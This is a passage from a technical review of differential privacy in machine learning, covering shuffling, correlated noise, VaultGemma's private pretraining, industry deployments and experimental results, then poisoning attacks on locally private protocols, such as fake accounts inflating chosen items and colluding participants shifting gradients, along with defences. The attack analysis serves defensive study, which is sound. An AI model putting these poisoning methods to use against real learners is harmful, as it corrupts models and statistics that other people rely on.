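At ε₀ = 7, the bound is not far above the 0.0032·LR for DP-SGD at ε = 1, and training takes only one pass over the data. But if the shuffler colludes with the learner, only the local guarantee remains, and at ε₀ = 7 a report can change an observer's odds on a guess about someone's data by a factor of about 1,100. Secure aggregation with distributed noise leaves even less protection when it fails.

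The privacy gain from shuffling also depends on how many people are shuffled together. If the learner knows who is in each batch of 10,000 and the shuffler mixes only within batches, a local ε₀ of 1 gives a central ε of 0.28 rather than 0.03.

### Noise that cancels over time

Subsampling requires random batches, which are hard to arrange if phones take part only when available. Correlated noise offers another way to improve accuracy. With a constant step size and no projection, θ after t steps depends on the sum of the first t noisy gradients. If the noise vectors are independent, their sum keeps growing, but a learner that stores its earlier noise can subtract part of it in later steps.

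Write G for the matrix whose rows are the gradients and Z for a matrix of independent Gaussian noise. Pillutla and colleagues describe mechanisms that use the noisy gradients

G + C⁻¹Z,

where C is a lower-triangular matrix, so each step's noise uses only current and earlier random draws. Ordinary DP-SGD is the case where C is the identity. Releasing G + C⁻¹Z is as private as releasing CG + Z, because anyone can compute either from the other. Changing the gradient of step t can change row t of CG and every later row, each in proportion to the matching entry in column t of C. The noise therefore has to be larger in proportion to the length of C's longest column.

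One good choice for C is the square root of the matrix that turns gradients into running sums. Each step then adds fresh noise and subtracts half of the fresh noise from the previous step, an eighth of that from two steps back, a sixteenth of that from three steps back, and so on. With 1,000 steps and each person taking part once, the fresh noise has to be about 1.8 times larger than in DP-SGD to give the same privacy. This makes the first few running sums noisier, but the noise in the last one is about 3.3 times that of a single DP-SGD step, compared with 32 times under DP-SGD.

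Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) prove in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* that correlated noise improves on DP-SGD by an amount that depends on how many directions the data mainly vary in and how unequal the curvature is. The method needs a party that adds the noise over many steps, so participants who each send one report and keep their noise secret cannot cancel one another's noise in this way.

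### Large models

Most of a language model's training data is used in pretraining. Some developers apply differential privacy only to the later fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected. VaultGemma, which Google released in 2025, used DP-SGD throughout pretraining. It has a billion parameters and was, at its release, the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start.

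The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, and the run took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences. The final guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The noise in each batch has a per-coordinate standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping length. For a sequence known to be in a batch, this noise alone would give an ε of about 11 after one step. The total over all steps can be as low as 2 because each sequence has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch.

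Large batches reduce the noise in the average gradient. Dividing by the batch size of 517,989 leaves a noise vector, over all billion parameters, with a length about 0.04 times the clipping length. If the same amount of noise were added to each sequence's gradient separately, as in the local model, the average would have noise about 27 times the clipping length. The team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to save computation and allow larger batches.

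Privacy still reduced the model's abilities. The table gives scores on school science exam questions (ARC-Easy), choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and trivia (TriviaQA).

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, not private | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

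The VaultGemma team compares its model's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. The largest gap is on trivia, which depends on rare facts. To test for memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorised text, while every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

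### Systems in use

Feldman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most industrial deployments relied on the local model because it required little trust. Companies have since built more systems that combine weak local noise, or none, with some way of hiding individual messages. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) cites a survey that found at least 42 deployments of all kinds. Harvard's engineering school describes a new public registry meant to make such systems easier to compare. The best-known example of the central model is the 2020 US census, where the government already held everyone's answers.

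Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses several of these designs. To discover new words, Google collects reports with a local ε of 10, which corresponds to a central ε of 0.32 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, according to the blog *Ted is writing things*. These guarantees cover a single word, so the protection for a whole person is weaker.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes training next-word prediction models with federated learning, secure aggregation and DP-FTRL, a method based on correlated noise. DP-FTRL suits phones because its guarantee does not require uniformly random batches.

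Google has also turned to trusted execution environments, processors that isolate a program even from the machine's owner and let a phone verify which program is running. The program can then add noise once, as a trusted party would. People have to trust the hardware and the published code instead of the company's staff. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) expected such hardware to matter more for generative AI. In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage announced a system for counting and summarising data this way in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*.

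By October 2025, Google was applying the system to generative AI features on people's devices. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Slides from a June 2026 USENIX conference report that the production workloads run a 4-billion-parameter language model inside the protected hardware, on up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. One use, discovering labels for the data, has an ε of 1 per user. These workloads analyse data and do not train large models. Speed and memory are still obstacles for models above 20 billion parameters.

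Apple uses differential privacy in its opt-in device analytics. It says the purpose is to prevent the company itself from seeing data about individual users, which global differential privacy alone could not do. MacStories, a news site about Apple, reported that the company had begun using the technique to improve Genmoji, its custom emoji generator, and planned to extend it to writing tools and image features.

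## What do the experiments show?

In experiments, local differential privacy works well for estimating a single number but poorly for fitting hundreds of coefficients with ε near 1. Neural networks have needed a far larger ε, or a guarantee that covers one training example instead of a whole person. Researchers also count ε in different ways, so their reported accuracies are hard to compare.

### Salaries

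Duchi and colleagues tested their median protocol on the 2010 salaries of 252,540 University of California employees. The median salary was about $25,000. Each run started at a random point between 0 and an upper limit r, and used each person's randomised sign once, at ε = 1. They did 400 runs for each of five values of r, from 1.5 to 16 times the true median.

In the comparison method, each person replaced their salary with r if it was higher, then added Laplace noise, and the learner took the median of the noisy values. Both methods aim to minimise the expected distance between θ and a random salary, so a natural measure of error is how far that distance exceeds its minimum. The excess for private gradient descent averaged less than $1 for every r, compared with about $0.25 without privacy. The comparison method's excess was about six times larger at its best r, which was twice the median,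 and usually several orders of magnitude larger.

An excess of $1 in expected distance can correspond to a much larger error in the median, because the expected distance is nearly flat around its minimum. If 2% of salaries fall in each $1,000 band near the median, the error is about $220.

Some of the rival method's error is bias. Duchi and his co-authors justify the method by arguing that symmetric noise does not change the median, but this fails for skewed data. If 60% of people hold 0 and 40% hold r, the median is 0, while the median of their noisy values is about 0.39r. When the noise is wide, the noisy median is close to the mean of the truncated data. This probably explains why r = 2 × median worked best, since the median is then in the middle of the range. The noise was also twice as large as a range from 0 to r requires, so the factor of six may overstate the advantage of gradient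 descent at that setting.

The mean is harder to estimate than the median because a few salaries are very large (14 people earned over $1 million). To estimate the mean, which was $39,531, half of the employees truncated their salaries and added Laplace noise.

| ε | Average error in the mean salary |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $11,849 |
| 0.5 | $3,923 |
| 1 | $2,373 |
| 2 | $1,439 |
| No privacy | $82 |

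These are the best results from 20 truncation rules, all using facts about the population that a real learner would not have. Even so, the error at ε = 1 is 6% of the mean, about the error expected from asking 300 people directly instead of 126,000.

### Drug use

In their second experiment, Duchi and colleagues estimated how often each of 27 drugs was involved in 959,715 visits to American emergency departments in 2004. The public data give only a total for each drug, so they generated artificial patients to match the totals, representing each patient as a list of 27 zeros and ones. They compared the cube version of their sampling method with Laplace noise at ε = ½, in 100 runs with samples of up to about 600,000 patients, and scored each run by its largest error among the 27 proportions. The worst sampling runs had smaller errors than the best Laplace runs.

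The size of the gain is less clear. The paper's introduction reports a roughly fivefold reduction in mean squared error, but its later account of the experiment reports a reduction in mean error by a factor of about √27 ≈ 5. These claims differ because cutting the error fivefold cuts the squared error 25-fold.

Laplace noise at this setting has a variance of 5,832 per entry. If patients randomise their zeros and ones directly, a cube report has entries of ±26.4 and a variance of at most 694, so the squared error falls about 8-fold and the error about 3-fold. If they first shift their answers to ±½, the entries are half as large, and the squared error falls about 34-fold and the error about 6-fold. The claim about mean error is roughly right for shifted answers, but neither claim fits unshifted ones. With 640,000 patients, Laplace noise would typically leave a largest error of about 0.2, which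 is useless for most drugs. Cube sampling would leave about 0.04 with shifted answers and 0.08 with unshifted ones.

### Predicting censorship

In the third experiment, Duchi and colleagues used private gradient descent to train a logistic regression that predicted from a post's words whether it had been censored. The data were 190,000 posts from Weibo, a Chinese blogging platform, of which the authorities had censored 90,000. The model used either the 458 words that appear in at least 0.5% of posts or the 24 that appear in at least 10%. Each of 25 runs trained on 142,500 posts and tested on the rest. The table gives the percentage of test posts that the model got wrong.

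| Words | ε | No privacy | Half-space sampling | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 458 | 1 | 25.6 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| 458 | 2 | 25.5 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
| 458 | 4 | 25.6 | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| 24 | 1 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 50.0 |
| 24 | 2 | 35.0 | 40.6 | 48.3 |
| 24 | 4 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 44.9 |

Always guessing "not censored" would be wrong 47.4% of the time. With Laplace noise, the error rate is higher than that in every row but the last. With half-space sampling at ε = 1, it is three or four percentage points lower than the constant guess, while the model without privacy is 12 points lower with 24 words and 22 points lower with 458.

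Increasing the vocabulary from 24 words to 458 improves the ordinary model by more than nine points but does not improve the private one. At ε = 1, half-space reports have a squared length of about 173L² with 24 words and 3,400L² with 458. The 142,500 training posts are therefore equivalent to about 820 clean gradients with 24 words but only about 42 with 458, which is too few to determine 458 coefficients.

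The added words are also rarer. When θ = 0, a post's gradient has an entry of size ½ for each listed word that the post contains, so a word found in 0.5% of posts contributes at most 0.0025 to the average gradient. This is smaller than the noise in the average of all 142,500 reports, which is about 0.007L per entry, where L grows with the number of listed words that a single post can contain. A learner who cannot avoid this noise does better to choose a few common words in advance.

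At ε = 1, Laplace noise gave the better result in three of the 25 runs with 458 words and in two with 24 words. Differences this small between two poor models depend a good deal on luck.

### Neural networks with ε in the hundreds

In 2018, Bhowmick and colleagues tested PrivUnit on larger models. They began with a simulated logistic regression with 500 parameters and 100,000 participants, at seven privacy levels from ε = 7.8 to no privacy. Below about ε = d/8, or 62.5 here, the fitted model was no better than one with all its coefficients at zero. Other sample sizes and dimensions gave similar results. But the problem was hard even without privacy. The true coefficient vector had length 4, so the all-zero model missed it by 4, and by the usual variance formula a fit without privacy would typically miss it by about 3.2, which left little room for extra noise.

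The four neural-network experiments simulated federated learning. In each round, a participant took several gradient steps on a batch of their own data and sent a randomised version of the total change in the parameters.

| Task | Parameters trained | Data per participant per round | ε for the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.3 million | 100 images | 50 to 500 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.1 million | 500 images | 100 to 5,000 |
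| Flickr photographs, 100 classes | 1.3 million | 128 images | 50 to 5,000 |
| Next word in Reddit comments | 13.4 million | 1,000 sentences | 100 to 10,000 |

Each report used a further ε of 10 for the length of the update. The first two networks started from random parameters. The Flickr model was pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. The language model was pretrained on Wikipedia, which gave it an accuracy of about 15.5% on Reddit before any private training.

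The paper plots the gap in accuracy between the private models and a model trained without privacy. Bhowmick and his co-authors describe the results as nearly comparable at large ε, with substantial losses at smaller values. The noise was large throughout. For the digit model, the noise in the average of a round's 200 reports was about four times as long as one participant's update at ε = 500, and about 21 times as long at ε = 50.

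These ε values apply to one report. In the intended deployment, each round would use 200 people out of ten million, so hardly anyone would report twice. The simulation had only 60,000 digit images and used each about 33 times, so it shows how accurate the method could be with fresh participants, but the model it trained is not private for those images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent experiments involve clients, such as phones or hospitals, that each hold many examples. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the usual protocol, LDPSGD. In each round, a client runs DP-SGD on its own data and sends the resulting model to the server. Authors call the method local because everything the server receives already has noise added. The privacy guarantee covers a single example.

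Accuracy can be high under guarantees of this general kind. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) reports 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 6 and 83.5% at ε = 10, close to the 84.1% reported for two standard privacy accounting methods applied to the same training. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, it reports 84.8% at ε = 6, against 86.8%.

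Training from scratch can also fail completely. *Privacy-Preserving Over-the-Air Federated Learning over Cell-Free Massive MIMO System with User-Centric Clustering* (2026) trains a network of 1,070,794 parameters on CIFAR-10, using devices that send their updates by radio. At ε = 50, its scheme reaches 47.7% accuracy, while three others stay near the 10% expected from guessing. At ε = 2, none of the four learns anything, because the noise in each coordinate is more than a million times stronger than the signal.

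Many authors therefore start from a pretrained model and train only a small part of it, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and learns a correction to them, the product BA of two thin matrices. If both matrices are noisy, multiplying them also multiplies their noise. Fixing one of them avoids this but limits what the model can learn. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) proposes a way to avoid both problems for language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It reports gains over earlier private methods of up to 11.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 46% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because these gains are measured against other noisy methods, they do not show how much privacy reduces accuracy.

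*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) adapts RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, to four language tasks at ε = 1, 2 and 3. Its method outperforms three others in every case, though by less as ε grows.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Action Recognition via Differentially Private Selective Tuning and Efficient Communication* (2026) has the clearest evidence that training fewer weights helps. Two clients fine-tuned a pretrained video model at ε = 1.33 and δ = 0.0001. Updating only selected weights instead of all of them raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points and cut each client's traffic per round from 1,456 MB to 3.1 MB. If traffic is proportional to the number of weights, the norm of the noise vector fell by a factor of about 22.

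*EFFEKT* (2026) tests a method that transfers knowledge from clients to a large pretrained model on the task of recognising cars in photographs. With δ = 0.00001 over 500 rounds, accuracy falls from 43.0% without privacy to 39.6% at ε = 50, 39.0% at ε = 10 and 35.6% at ε = 5.

Experiments that randomise each person's data once under pure ε-LDP give much worse results. *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) randomises a representation of each person's data, not a gradient. Classification accuracy is 90% without noise. At ε = 1, it is 12% with PrivUnit and 10% with Laplace noise. At ε = 10, it is 32% with PrivUnit and 12% with Laplace noise.

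### One round or the whole run

Some papers report ε for a single exchange, and others report the total. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.2 every time a client communicates with the server. Simple addition gives a total of 10 after 50 exchanges. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) tracks the total, which rises from 0.11 after one round to 0.36 after ten on a banking data set, and from 0.71 to 2.42 on another. Both totals grow by a factor of roughly the square root of ten.

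Cyffers (2025) recalls in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that Apple's first deployment advertised an ε of 1 but allowed a total of 16 per day. Simply adding the daily limits gives an ε of 480 after a month.

### One example, one weight or one person

*Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines LDP for two data sets that differ in a single sample. Yuan and colleagues likewise protect a single item of an agent's data, and *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), which fine-tunes language models, protects a single record. Duchi and his co-authors use a definition that allows a participant's entire input to change.

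Per-record and per-person guarantees are the same if everyone holds one data point. Otherwise, as *Local Differential Privacy based Federated Learning for Internet of Things* (2020) points out, a guarantee of ε per record weakens to mε for a person with m records. If ten clients share the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 equally, an ε of 6 per image allows an ε of up to 30,000 for a client's whole collection, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

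The privacy unit can be as small as a single model weight. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* compares LDPSGD at ε = 85 per sample with LDP-FL, which applies randomised response to each weight at ε = 2.5. The smaller ε does not imply stronger privacy for the whole message, because the likelihood ratios multiply across the weights. For a model with a million weights, the bound on the whole message is ε = 2.5 million.

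A privacy guarantee can also cover only part of each example. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reaches 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 by protecting only the images, not their labels. Central DP-SGD, which protects both, reaches 56.4% when trained from scratch at the same ε, with δ = 0.00001.

That figure is a useful check on local results. Since a local guarantee is also a central one, a locally private method should not easily beat the best central method at the same ε. *Privacy-enhanced federated learning via asynchronous aggregation and local differential perturbation* (2026) reports 82.6% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 68.4% at ε = 0.1. Unless the method is a major advance for central training too, its ε probably covers only part of the training run, or the model was first trained on other data.

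### Secret batches and large δ

Some of the stated ε values rely on amplification by subsampling. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* reaches ε = 3 on one task with noise of 0.36 times the clipping length. For an example known to be in the batch, the same noise gives an ε of about 15 in a single step, at δ = 0.00001.

*EFFEKT* labels its results as local privacy, but it counts the random choice of a tenth of the clients in each round towards its privacy guarantee. A client can keep its own batches secret from the server, but the server chooses the clients and so knows which ones take part. Each client takes part in about 50 of the 500 rounds. By a rough calculation, noise that gives ε = 5 under this accounting gives about ε = 19 against the server.

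*Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) reports results for ResNet-18, an image network, at ε between 0.16 and 0.5 and δ = 0.02, the reciprocal of the batch size. These ε values would give strong privacy if δ were tiny, but at 0.02 a method could publish one example in 50 without any noise and still meet the guarantee.

### Public pretraining

Pretraining makes private results look better because much of the model's ability comes from data that the guarantee does not cover. Cyffers objects in particular to experiments that pretrain on ImageNet or CIFAR-100 and treat CIFAR-10 as the private data, since these datasets overlap. A fair report would give the model's accuracy before it saw any private data, as Bhowmick and colleagues did for their language model. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a private model with 80% accuracy gained 30 points from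 the private data or none.

Cyffers nevertheless thinks that researchers pay too much attention to small ε. Choosing a weaker trust model or protecting only the labels can lower ε without making anyone safer, and a local method with a large ε may protect people better than a central method with a small one. With Gaussian noise, if n participants each have a local ε, their average has a central ε of about ε/√n, so a local ε of 10 with 10,000 participants corresponds to a central ε of about 0.1.

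A large ε can also be reasonable when there are many possible answers. With randomised response at ε = ln 3, a report of which of 3,790 emoji someone used is wrong 99.92% of the time. Giving the true answer with probability 3/4, as in Warner's survey, takes an ε of about 9.3. But if an observer has already narrowed the answer down to two emoji, a report naming one of them at this ε changes the odds between them by a factor of about 11,000.

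## Does the noise make learning easier to sabotage?

Local privacy lets a small group of dishonest participants distort the average gradient much more than they could without it. In the running example, every honest half-space report is about 27L long, because a much shorter report would either be biased or reveal too much. The learner has to accept vectors of this length from everyone, so a dishonest participant can skip the randomiser and send any vector of that length.

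If 1% of participants collude and all send the same vector, they shift the average report by 0.27L. Without privacy, the learner could reject any gradient longer than L, so the same people could shift the average by only 0.01L if their true gradients cancel out, or 0.02L if their true gradients all point one way and they send the opposite.

More data does not help if the same fraction of people lie. Honest randomisation adds noise of about 0.027L to the average of a million reports, and this noise shrinks as n grows, but the liars' shift stays at 0.27L. On a quadratic risk with curvature h, the shift moves the point where training settles by 0.27L/h. On a linear loss whose average gradient is shorter than 0.27L, the liars can reverse the gradient and drive θ to the wrong edge of Θ. If 3.6% of participants collude, they can cancel even a gradient of length L that everyone else shares.

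The damage grows with the length of the reports, so it depends on the randomiser. The table uses d = 100, with δ = 0.00001 for the Gaussian. For the two methods that add noise, honest reports have no maximum length, and the table assumes the liars send vectors of typical length.

| Randomiser | Length of a report | Shift when 1% collude |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most L | 0.01L to 0.02L |
| PrivUnit, ε = 8 | 3.7L | 0.04L |
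| PrivUnit, ε = 1 | 25L | 0.25L |
| Half-space sampling, ε = 1 | 27L | 0.27L |
| Gaussian noise, ε = 1 | 75L | 0.75L |
| Noise that depends only on length, ε = 1 | 200L | 2L |

### Attacks that no learner can detect

Honest half-space reports have a variance of 7.3L² in every direction, whatever the gradients are. Ten thousand identical reports from liars would double the variance in the direction they chose, and a learner who checked it over the whole run would notice. To stay within normal random variation, the liars would have to scatter their reports, which would cut their shift to about 0.05L.

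In a subtler attack, each liar draws a point at random from the half of the sphere that faces the target direction, as if the privacy coin always landed heads. These reports average 2.16L in that direction, so if 1% of participants lie, they shift the overall average by about 0.022L. If the honest gradients point evenly in all directions, the full set of reports has exactly the same distribution as if nobody lied and 2.16% of people really had gradients of length L in the target direction. No test on the reports can tell these two situations apart.

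Cheu and colleagues prove that every noninteractive LDP protocol has a weakness of this kind. With m liars among n people, an attack can shift an estimated average by roughly

(m/n)·(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

up to a constant factor. The proof uses the fact that any ε-LDP randomiser for a yes-or-no value is equivalent to Warner's randomised response followed by some processing that no longer depends on the value. A liar skips the randomised response and applies the processing to whichever answer they like.

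For gradients, a protocol in the same paper comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. The learner publishes a random direction for each participant, who uses randomised response to report whether their gradient points towards or away from it. The learner then multiplies the direction by 27L or −27L accordingly. Honest reports have the same distribution as in half-space sampling, so the accuracy is the same. The privacy guarantee holds even if the learner picks the directions dishonestly. A dishonest participant controls only one bit, so 1% of participants colluding can cause a shift of about 0.02L, or about 0.08L if the attacker sees the directions before choosing whom to corrupt. Most of the 0.27L shift therefore comes from letting participants choose their own random direction.

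Liars can do more damage when the learner is estimating how common each of d categories is. Those who only misstate their category can change the estimated distribution by about m/n, while those who choose their reports freely can change it by about m√d/(εn), which is ten times as much with 100 categories at ε = 1. To do this, they pick half of the categories at random and send reports typical of people in that half. A private report contains so little evidence about a random half that the learner must magnify it greatly, which also magnifies the effect of the false reports. The attack is stronger by a further factor of about √d if each person sends one randomised bit per category, using their own randomness.

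### Lying about data or lying about reports

In these attacks, liars tamper with the report itself. A person who types a false salary into an unmodified app does much less harm, because the app randomises the false value like any other.

Li, Berrett and Yu (2022) study this milder case in *On robustness and local differential privacy*. A fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution, but every device randomises as the protocol requires. They prove that the worst-case error is at least the larger of the error from privacy alone and the error from bad data alone. In the estimation problems they study, the best methods match this bound, so privacy does not make bad data more harmful. For example, estimating the median by private gradient descent is robust and achieves the best possible rate.

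Suppose 1% of people want to push up the estimated median salary. If they claim enormous salaries but follow the protocol, gradient descent settles at the 50.5th percentile of the honest salaries, the same as without privacy. If they skip the randomised response and always report "my salary is higher", it settles at the 51.1st percentile at ε = 1 and at the 60th percentile at ε = 0.1.

*Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (Chhor and Sentenac, 2022) analyses tampering after randomisation. A learner estimates the frequencies of d categories from batches of k reports, and an adversary controls a fraction of the batches. Without privacy, the adversary adds an error proportional to 1/√k. Privacy increases this error by a factor of about √d/ε, so the total error exceeds the sum of the errors that privacy and tampering would each cause alone.

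### Fake accounts

An attacker can buy accounts instead of persuading real people to lie. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, cite prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account, so 10,000 accounts would cost $300 to $5,000. Their attacker wants to make chosen items look popular, for example to promote a phishing page as a common browser homepage.

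One experiment estimated the shares of 102 cities in US census data on about 390,000 people. A version of Warner's method for many categories sends the true city more often than any other, but at ε = 1 only 2.6% of the time. The learner subtracts the expected number of false reports and multiplies the remainder by about 60. When 5% of users were fake accounts, the combined estimated share of ten chosen cities rose by 272 percentage points, to more than 100%. Forcing the estimates to be non-negative and add up to 100% reduced the gain to 43 points.

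In a second protocol, each person sends one randomised bit per city. The fake accounts set the bits for all ten target cities to 1, which an honest person would do less than once in 250,000 reports. The learner could find and remove almost all of these accounts, and the gain fell to zero. Attackers can avoid detection by having each fake account promote a random subset of the targets, but the gain is smaller. In a third protocol, where people send short hashed messages, the attackers still gained 43 points despite both defences. When people send only the name of one city, a false report looks like any other, so this kind of detection cannot work.

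Cao and colleagues also attacked a protocol that finds the most common items. Fake accounts making up 5% of users put ten chosen items into the top 15 on all three data sets. Accounts that picked a target item but randomised it honestly promoted none of the ten, even when they made up 10% of users. This agrees with the theory that tampering with reports is much more powerful than lying about data.

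Researchers have since widened the range of targets. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) cites attacks on estimated means and variances and on lists of items that often occur together. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) extends the attacks to rankings and calls for new defences.

### Why discarding outliers works less well

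Systems that train a model across many machines often use robust aggregation to guard against sabotage. Instead of averaging all the gradients, the learner takes their median or discards those far from the rest. This works when honest gradients are close together, but privacy noise spreads them out, so a false gradient no longer looks unusual.

*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) made this argument precise. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for participants who may behave arbitrarily.) The standard guarantee for robust aggregation requires the spread of the honest gradients to be at most a constant times the length of their average. One of the most tolerant rules, MDA, averages the most tightly clustered subset of gradients, and its constant is about 35 when 1% of participants are malicious. Without privacy, the guarantee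 holds while the average gradient is longer than about 0.03L. With half-space reports, the average must be longer than 0.77L, so the guarantee fails long before training reaches the optimum.

Averaging reduces the noise, but if the learner averages reports in groups before looking for outliers, liars' reports get mixed with honest ones. With 1% liars and groups of 50, each average still has noise of about 3.8L, and about 40% of the groups contain a liar. The learner also has few comparable reports, because it normally sends each participant a different θ. To use robust aggregation, it has to send the same θ to many people.

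A machine that holds many examples can average its own gradients before adding noise. Guerraoui and colleagues show that, with a fixed fraction of malicious machines, the number of examples per step must grow in proportion to the square root of the number of model parameters to satisfy the standard condition. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, they put the required number at more than 5,000 examples per step.

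The experiment trained a logistic regression with 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites, using 11 machines, 5 of them malicious. With 50 examples per machine per step, training still worked with either the privacy noise or the attack alone, but the two together noticeably impaired it. With 500 examples, it worked with both together. With 10, the noise alone hampered it.

The standard condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that an attack will succeed. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, obtained a better result with a different rule. Suppose n machines hold m examples each, f of the machines are malicious, and G measures how much the honest machines' data differ. Up to logarithms, the best possible error is

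d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)/(ε²m²) + (f/n)G².

The first term is the error due to privacy, and the last is the error due to robustness. The middle term is the extra error from requiring both, and it is smaller than the first whenever the model has more parameters than there are malicious machines. The analysis covers machines that hold many examples each, such as hospital servers, but not people who each hold one data point.

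The aggregation rule SMEA exploits the fact that privacy noise spreads evenly over all directions. A half-space report 27L long, for example, has a standard deviation of 2.7L in any one direction. Attackers who push in one direction increase the spread of the reports in that direction. SMEA therefore averages the subset of messages whose spread in its widest direction is smallest. Coordinate-wise medians do not use this information, and their guarantee has an extra factor of d in the middle term. But searching through all the subsets is practical only with a small number of machines.

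*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) presents *Byz-Clip21-SGD2M*, an algorithm that combines robust aggregation with clipping and two kinds of momentum, which average gradients over time. It needs fewer assumptions about the data. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) points out that privacy and robustness interfere with each other. Noise changes the statistics that a robust rule relies on, and a rule that drops or reweights updates changes the sensitivity calculation behind the privacy guarantee.

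### Making devices prove that they randomised

Another approach is to stop liars from choosing their reports. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation, in which a device proves that it is running the approved program. Cryptography can do something similar without trusted hardware. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) describes a protocol for counting categories:

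1. The participant's device chooses some random numbers and commits to them and to the private value. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the server can't see inside and the device can't change the contents.
2. The server sends random numbers of its own.
3. The two sets of random numbers together determine the report. The device sends it with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the report is correct without revealing the private value.

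The device can send only the prescribed report or nothing. Dishonest participants can still commit to a false value, and they can drop out when they dislike the result. In the running example, if a similar protocol covered half-space sampling, 1% of participants could shift the average by 0.01L by committing to false gradients. If they also dropped out whenever the privacy coin landed tails, the shift would be about 0.016L, compared with 0.27L if they could choose their reports freely.

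Shuffling improves privacy but does not stop false reports. It also creates a new problem in the many shuffled protocols where each person adds a small share of the noise, because participants who skip their share weaken everyone else's privacy. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) describes a known remedy in which honest users add extra noise to make up for the number of participants expected to cheat. The paper also says that the local model inherently resists poisoning because the user's side can verify the randomisation, but that holds only if some mechanism enforces the check. Otherwise, the attacks of Cheu, Cao and their colleagues work.

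Secret randomness shared between participants offers a compromise between local and central privacy. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) proposes CafCor, a method in which each pair of participants shares a random seed that nobody else knows. Participants use these seeds to add correlated noise, and the server applies robust aggregation. The privacy guarantee holds even if malicious participants collude with the server. CafCor is much more accurate than local privacy and nearly as accurate as central privacy. However, a million participants form about 500 billion pairs, so the method suits a group of hospitals better than a million phones.

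### Central privacy and robustness support each other

A trusted party can clip every raw gradient to length L, so 1% of participants can shift the average by at most 0.02L. Li and colleagues note that it can also compute a robust estimate from the raw data and then add noise, which is impossible when each person must randomise their data first.

Central differential privacy also directly limits the influence of a few false records. Changing k records changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^(kε). *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) calls this property group privacy. At ε = 0.1, ten false records change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.7. For 10,000 false records, the limit is too large to be useful.

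Local privacy gives the same protection against false data, but not against false reports, because a participant who makes up a report bypasses the private randomiser.

Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei noticed the connection between privacy and robust statistics in 2009. They also gave a general way to turn a robust estimator into a private one, called propose-test-release. The method proposes a limit on how much one record can change the estimate, tests privately whether the limit holds comfortably for the data at hand, and releases a noisy estimate only if it does. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, found a conversion that loses less accuracy. For each possible answer t, it counts the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make the robust estimator return t. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to

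exp(−(ε/2) × number of changed records).

Moving the median k places up the sorted list takes about k changed records. If the values near the median are evenly spaced, the private answer at ε = 1 is within ten places of the true median more than 99% of the time, even in a list of a million.

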